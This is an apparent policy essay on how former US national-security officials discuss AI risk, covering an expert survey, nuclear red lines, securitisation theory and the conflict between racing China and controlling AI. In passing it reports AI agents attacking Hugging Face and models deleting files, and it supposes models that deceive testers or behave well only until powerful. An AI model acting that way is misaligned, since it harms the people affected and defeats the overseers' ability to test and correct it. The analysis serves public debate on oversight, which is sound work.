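Respondents agreed most strongly about nuclear weapons, with 96% saying that only humans should decide to use them and 89% saying that AI should not autonomously control the systems through which leaders detect attacks and send orders to nuclear forces. Almost all of them therefore supported the principle behind the Senate Armed Services Committee's ban on using AI in launch decisions.

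Support was lower for other red lines, meaning uses of AI that respondents would rule out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| AI starting military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| Autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| Autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| Lethal weapons acting without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

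The two least popular red lines are close to the limits Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon. The former officials who defended the company called its limits mainstream, and a modest majority of these respondents agreed. The wording of the question may have lowered support for a ban on mass surveillance, because a person can object to surveillance on constitutional grounds without thinking it will start a war.

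Forty-two people answered the optional section on nuclear weapons. Their greatest fears were that AI would give commanders a wrong or ambiguous recommendation and that commanders would trust it under time pressure, neither of which requires AI to have goals of its own. Of those respondents, 62% placed each fear in their top three.

### What 93% support for regulation means

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 93% of the experts who answered its cybersecurity questions favoured "mandatory regulations". Only 42 people answered this section, so 93% is about 39 people. IST's question was also narrower than this suggests, asking which regulatory approach to AI's cyber risks would be most effective. The 93% combines the 36% who chose a mix of federal minimum standards and rules for each sector, the 31% who chose standards for each sector, and the 26% who chose mandatory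 federal requirements for all sectors.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the word "mandatory" to describe only the last option, which about 11 people chose. Those who chose other options may also have wanted binding rules, but IST's published figures do not establish that. A person can also name the most effective form of regulation without wanting Congress to pass it. Cybersecurity Dive reported the result more carefully, as a disagreement over the right way to regulate.

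A question put to the whole sample better shows how much regulation mattered to them. When asked about the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks, second only to slow response to attacks, at 59%. Many were therefore concerned about the lack of rules, but this falls well short of a consensus for any particular law.

### The foreword by Shanahan and Reiner

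Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who runs IST, wrote the foreword. Shanahan is the retired general who had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without accepting its prediction. Reiner, a former official, had signed the March letter to Congress in defence of Anthropic.

They begin with the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the probability that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a danger Des Browne also cited. Their conclusion is milder than Browne's in that they want government and industry to build the capacity to test AI systems thoroughly, which respondents also said was missing. They tell AI companies that experts still disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and that releasing models faster without better tests means learning the answer "the hard way".

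Much of Shanahan and Reiner's argument is about competition. They cite Andy Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who advised looking for lasting advantages instead of matching each of a rival's moves. They present testing as such an advantage, which may appeal to conservatives who want to stay ahead of China. But a country gains little from discovering that a model is dangerous if its companies release it anyway, and Shanahan and Reiner do not say who should have the power to stop them.

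They are also too confident in the survey. They write that the sample size was meant to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error, but if IST's contacts worry about AI more than other officials do, inviting more of them won't correct that bias.

### Why support stays private

IST said in its press release that the anonymous consensus for mandatory regulation "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". The consensus is weaker than IST claimed, but the broader contrast between anonymous and public statements is real. These respondents gave loss of control a median probability of one in three, while most of the former officials who testified or wrote about chips and espionage did not mention loss of control.

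IST gave no reason and published no figures on what respondents had said in public. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that many of them still work for the government. A serving official usually can't campaign against the administration's policy and keep the job, and President Trump had publicly rejected calls for strict rules.

Retired officials are freer to speak, but they may hope for another appointment or advise companies that sell to the Pentagon. Fear for their careers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies also had jobs to lose when they signed an open letter warning of losing control. Those signatories could rely on their own knowledge of the technology. Several of IST's respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise, and a former official who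 feels that lack may prefer answering an anonymous survey to facing questions from a Senate committee.

Former officials also need an organisation behind them to turn an opinion into testimony. Carson and Beall lead groups that campaign on AI, and Pottinger and Feith work at think tanks with an interest in China. Their employers give them time to write, and committees know where to find them. A retired colonel who privately puts the chance of loss of control at 30% has no such support and may never be invited to testify. If this is right, the former officials whom conservatives hear are a poor guide to what the profession thinks, because most of them have jobs that include speaking about AI or China.

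The survey can't confirm that individuals hold back in public. The people who answered it may be different from those who testify, and more worried about AI to begin with. A researcher would have to compare what the same people say in private and in public, which outsiders can't do because IST promised confidentiality.

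## Does national-security advocacy crowd out misalignment?

Most of the former officials who testified about China did not mention loss of control, and some critics think this kind of advocacy leads politicians away from misalignment. Their argument has four premises:

- People who spend their careers in defence or intelligence learn to look for adversaries.
- The committees and journalists who invite them want to hear about China.
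- Attention is limited, so legislators who think about China think less about misalignment.
- Measures for winning a race conflict with measures for keeping AI under control.

Old habits or being invited to the wrong events would each be enough to make a speaker focus on China. The harm, if any, depends on whether legislators can attend to both dangers and whether the measures against them conflict. Talk about China takes nothing away from misalignment if legislators can attend to both. And if the same measures help against both, a legislator who cares only about China may still vote for what an AI researcher worried about misalignment wants.

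### How people come to treat an issue as a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. In their account, a speaker with authority tells an audience that something it values (the *referent object*) may not survive, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The speaker succeeds only if the audience agrees, which it may do even if the danger is not real.

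*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) gives an example of how much people's reaction to deaths depends on whether they see the cause as an attack. In the example, a power station near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, while a missile fired across the same border kills five. Most people would call the neighbour insane for bombing the power station but would not be surprised if it bombed the missile site.

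Former officials are well placed to make such claims because audiences believe they know about secret threats. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that people put up little resistance to claims about abstract threats. A congressman who uses a chatbot for his correspondence has his own opinion of chatbots, but he has no experience of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He therefore has little basis for disputing a retired general's account of it. This explains why he would listen to the general, but not why the general would name China as the threat instead of the AI.

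The referent object, meaning whatever is said to be under threat, can be one nation or all of humanity. Scholars call it *macrosecuritisation* when it is all of humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American texts on AI and found that scientists and technical organisations mostly wrote about a threat to humanity, while the government's national-security bodies wrote more about adversaries.

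The political scientist Nathan Sears thought this difference could decide whether governments act. Deogin recounts that Sears studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. Governments responded at least partly to four. They failed when the great powers put their own security first, as when they abandoned early plans for international control of atomic energy. Deogin concludes that presenting superintelligence as a matter of American security makes a pause or a joint international project much harder to achieve.

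Sears' ten cases can't establish that national-security language caused the failures to cooperate. Governments that already distrust each other will probably both talk about national security and refuse to cooperate, so their rivalry could explain both. The cases are better evidence that rivalry hinders cooperation than that a retired general makes things worse by using that language.

### Two commissions that wanted to move faster

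Critics can point to two official commissions. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In 2021 the commissioners warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that they asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

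Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in an NSCAI text that they date to 2019. They also labelled passages by subject and compared the results with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI:

| Share of all labels | NSCAI text | Biden's executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Congress had asked the commissioners about national security, which explains part of this contrast. They also addressed control, recommending in 2021 that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China.

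The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are appointed by congressional leaders, went further in 2024 and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. This is the clearest official example of what the critics fear, because the commission proposed responding to China by building the technology that might escape control.

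A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that such a race is self-defeating. They accepted two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argued, China's leaders would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it could leave them defenceless. An AI powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces would also be very hard for its own makers to stop if it were misaligned. Katzke and Futerman added that the race could undermine liberal democracy.

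Someone who expects a smaller advantage from superintelligence can reject their conclusion, but also has much less reason to want a Manhattan Project.

### Danzig on why superiority is not security

Some former officials worry about accidents as well as enemies. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, wrote in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that people who talk about an AI arms race misunderstand the real risks and create new ones. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, questioned the armed forces' reliance on AI in command and control in his book *Future Peace*. Richard Danzig, one of the former Navy secretaries who defended Anthropic in March 2026, made the argument most fully in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018).

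Danzig accepts that the armed forces have good reasons to want better technology than any enemy. The usual justification is deterrence, the idea that an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. But deterrence, he writes, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence." It works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so more advanced American weapons will not make a faulty program behave better.

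He then argues that accidents are to be expected. AI and other new technologies are complex, opaque, unfamiliar and connected to one another. Their users will make errors, and enemies will sabotage them. The technologies will also produce *emergent effects*, which nobody designed and appear only when parts or systems interact.

Military history has many examples of such failures. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo was larger than its designers had estimated, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy. The operator did not overrule it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died, as Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) recounts.

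When the United States develops a technology, other countries soon copy or steal it, and Danzig expects many of them to spend less on safety. Their accidents can harm Americans too, because a computer virus or a pathogen does not stay in the country that released it. More users also mean more interactions between systems. If two armed forces each operate ten AI systems, and every system can affect all the others, there are 190 pairs that might interact badly. If three more countries copy the technology and each deploys ten systems, there are 1,225 pairs, more than six times as many, although the number of systems has grown only two and a half times.

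Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control. Nobody can estimate this risk reliably, and he sees no way to eliminate it. He also expects that keeping a human "in the loop", with the final say over an attack, won't help much. That person sees the battle through screens, so if the machine misidentifies a target, it also gives them false information to base their decision on.

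His remedies fall well short of a halt. He wants the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and engineers to design systems that fail safely, perhaps with built-in off switches. He also wants the United States to work with its opponents on shared controls, accident reports, norms and treaties. He told Breaking Defense that arms control had been laborious and imperfect but had made the world safer, since there are nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens many experts expected in the 1960s.

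Danzig uses "loss of control" broadly, to include brief accidents that people can end. His argument doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, and he considered ordinary error far more likely than a machine that turns hostile. The argument still covers misalignment, because he asks engineers to assume that a system will do things they did not intend. OpenAI's agents did something unintended when they attacked Hugging Face, and a better deterrent against China would not have prevented the attack.

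Danzig's argument also has a gap. If nobody can estimate the risk of accidents, nobody can show that it exceeds the risk of falling behind a hostile country. A Pentagon planner could accept everything Danzig says about accidents and still choose superiority as the lesser danger, but would have to plan for the accidents.

Danzig, Scharre and Latiff show that people with careers in defence can worry about AI itself, but three authors are too few to show what is typical. IST's respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, which supports the premise about training, although many also worried about loss of control. Former officials seem to notice adversaries first but still recognise other dangers.

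### Who wants to hear about China?

The premise about invitations is better supported. The House Select Committee on China invites people who can talk about competition with China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Former officials who know this have a reason to mention China even if something else worries them more.

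But technology companies were making the same argument without help from retired officers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on AI safety tests would "let China take the lead". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every one of its proposals.

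In one of Transformer's stories, the usual roles are reversed, with an AI executive warning about a foreign adversary and an intelligence official doubting him. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

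If former officials stopped testifying, committees would still hear about the AI race from companies that want contracts or lighter regulation. Critics would have to show that former officials add to the pressure from these companies, for instance by persuading legislators who would not have believed Zuckerberg, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Concern about losing control sometimes came before concern about China. Jason Matheny researched threats to human survival at Oxford before directing IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Danzig reproduced Matheny's IARPA checklist for new programmes, which included how soon a rival could turn a technology into a weapon and the question "If the technology is leaked, stolen, or copied, would we regret having developed it?" Matheny then worked at the NSCAI and in the Biden White House, and Transformer, citing *Wired*, names him among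 the people behind the 2022 export controls on chips.

Transformer adds that the controls were partly a response to fears about AGI, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy, which focuses on global catastrophes, had funded two of the research organisations that shaped the administration's thinking. So people who feared catastrophe from AI helped to build the competition agenda. (The foundation, now Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.)

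### Does attention run out?

Attention is limited within a single hearing. Each member has a few minutes, and Representative Tokuda used hers up before anyone could answer her question about loss of control. Over a year, however, Congress can hold more hearings, hire more staff, and drop other subjects, so an hour spent on chips need not reduce the time for misalignment.

Campaigners on other AI issues make the same complaint about warnings of superintelligence. A critic writes in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of existential risk draws attention, resources and regulation away from people whom AI already harms. The evidence that generals draw attention away from misalignment is similar to the evidence that misalignment draws attention away from biased algorithms and automated weapons, and both are weak, so anyone who believes the first claim should take the second seriously.

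Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that total attention to AI risk can grow. After the Hugging Face attack, more people talked about loss of control, including Leah Siskind at a hawkish institute, and Senator Hawley opened an investigation, while Congress kept working on chip exports. But this was a single, dramatic episode, and a subtler danger with no incident behind it might still get less attention because of concerns about China.

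People may also judge a rule differently once they see AI as a race. Writers for Lawfare, a website on national-security law, accept that superior American AI is beneficial at the margin. They object when politicians treat that marginal benefit as an imperative instead of weighing the costs and benefits of regulation as they would for any other technology. A legislator who sees AI as a race can hear all about misalignment and still reject every remedy because each one slows the country down a little. Counting the minutes spent on each subject would not detect this effect.

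### When racing conflicts with control

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that talking about an AI race, as well as running one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Talk can do this because developers and governments act on what they believe. If American leaders think China is six months behind, they may skip a three-month test, even if China is not trying to build the same thing. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy.

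Belief in an AI race can change why governments keep safety rules. Chatham House (2023) warned that governments might come to see ethical principles as a way to get ahead. A government that tests models because tested models sell better has little reason to continue if testing makes it lose the lead.

Security specialists disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps replies that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate, so moving through it faster could make the world more stable. Her argument is about misjudgement between governments, though, and a shorter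 period also leaves researchers less time to find out whether they can control the system.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows that a lead's effect on risk may depend on its size. A country that is far behind does not use a risky technology until it can make it safe. A country close behind a bitter enemy will gamble on the technology to gain an advantage, and the risk to everyone then falls if it catches up. In this model, export controls make the world safer if they keep China far behind, but more dangerous if they leave it slightly behind and hostile. The argument that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety leaves out how the country behind will act during that time.

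RAND offers a reply that may appeal to conservatives. Its researchers describe five races, including one to manage large-scale risks from AI. If damaging incidents become common, a country that handles them well could gain an advantage in the other four. This argument is plausible for faults that users notice, such as a model deleting files, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful, because caution burdens its developer immediately while customers see no difference.

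### Company boards and defence investments

Critics also suspect that former officials say what suits the companies they advise. Some of these ties are public. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic appointed former senators and former senior defence and intelligence officials to a new council on national security. Jacob Helberg sat on the US-China commission when it proposed the Manhattan-style programme. Transformer describes him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces. He has since become an under secretary of state.

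Such appointments give a former official a reason to want the company to prosper, but they do not prove that he changed his opinions, because a company that wants government business will prefer advisers who already believe the armed forces need its products. Helberg's post is relevant to a proposal that could mean more public money for AI, but one member's tie to Palantir can't explain a recommendation by a commission of 12.

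Much less is known about former officials' investments in defence companies. Senior appointees file a final financial disclosure when they leave office, and after that they generally do not have to tell the public which shares they own. A listener therefore can't usually find out whether a retired general who asks for faster military adoption of AI would profit from it. Witnesses could volunteer this information.

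Knowing only that someone advises "an AI company" also predicts little about his views, because the companies disagree. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips. Both appeal to competition with China. Knowing which company pays an adviser might help predict his view of chip sales, but not whether he talks about China.

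Anthropic also fits poorly with the theory that company money buys silence about misalignment. It funds Brad Carson's political group, yet Carson has asked for rules on companies' internal tests. Critics can answer that Anthropic expects to comply with such rules more easily than its rivals, but that would give the company an interest in encouraging warnings about misalignment. When Danzig published his criticism of superiority, he too had a tie, as a senior adviser to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon.

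Among the former officials described so far, a person's current job predicts their message better than ties to a company do. Pottinger runs a China programme and warns about China, and Beall works for a group worried about superintelligence and warns about that. They may have chosen those jobs because of what they already believed. To find out whether the jobs shaped the message, a researcher would have to compare what officials argued before and after each appointment.

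### Policies that serve both aims, and policies that divide them

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect of securitisation depends more on how a speaker describes the threat and which measures follow than on whether the speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity. If a government makes AI developers block help with biological weapons because it fears an attack on its own cities, it also makes other countries safer, even if it didn't intend to. States first gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

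| Policy | Competition with China | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Makes theft harder | Helps, if the company also guards against its own models |
| Government testing | Finds models that could help enemy hackers | Helps, if testers look for deception and can delay a release |
| Faster military adoption | Strengthens American forces | Puts systems into use before people understand them |
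| American pause | Lets China catch up | Gives researchers time |
| Verified limits agreed with China | Restrain both countries | Slow the most dangerous work in both |

Securing model weights is the clearest case of overlap. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them and has enough computing power can run the model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government might order companies to protect weights from China, which would also keep them from terrorists and make uncontrolled progress in AI less likely. The same protections, like the access controls Feith proposed, could also help contain a misaligned model. But if security leads a company to shut out independent researchers as well as spies, fewer people will be able to notice that a model deceives its testers.

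Former officials who recommend government testing help address misalignment only if they also specify what the testers should look for and who may stop a release. An intelligence agency that worries about China will test whether a model can break into a power grid, but it may not test whether the model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching.

The national-security and misalignment agendas conflict over whether to pause AI development. If only American companies stop, China gains on them, and nobody whose main concern is the American lead will accept that. Former officials who have spent years telling Congress that China must not catch up would find it hard to recommend a pause later, even after a serious accident. The critics' argument is strongest on this point, though it applies much less to Beall, who told Congress from the start that there were two races.

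An agreement with China would remove the main objection to a pause, because both countries would stop. Talk of a race makes such an agreement harder to reach. Sacks was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

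The same administration nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to hold talks with China on superintelligence and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Danzig had recommended shared reporting of accidents eight years earlier. Each country can use such a channel to warn the other about an escaped system and keep building, so neither gives up its position in the race. Limits on what they build would require each government to let the other inspect its data centres, and officials who have spent their careers guarding secrets from China will probably be the hardest to persuade to allow this.
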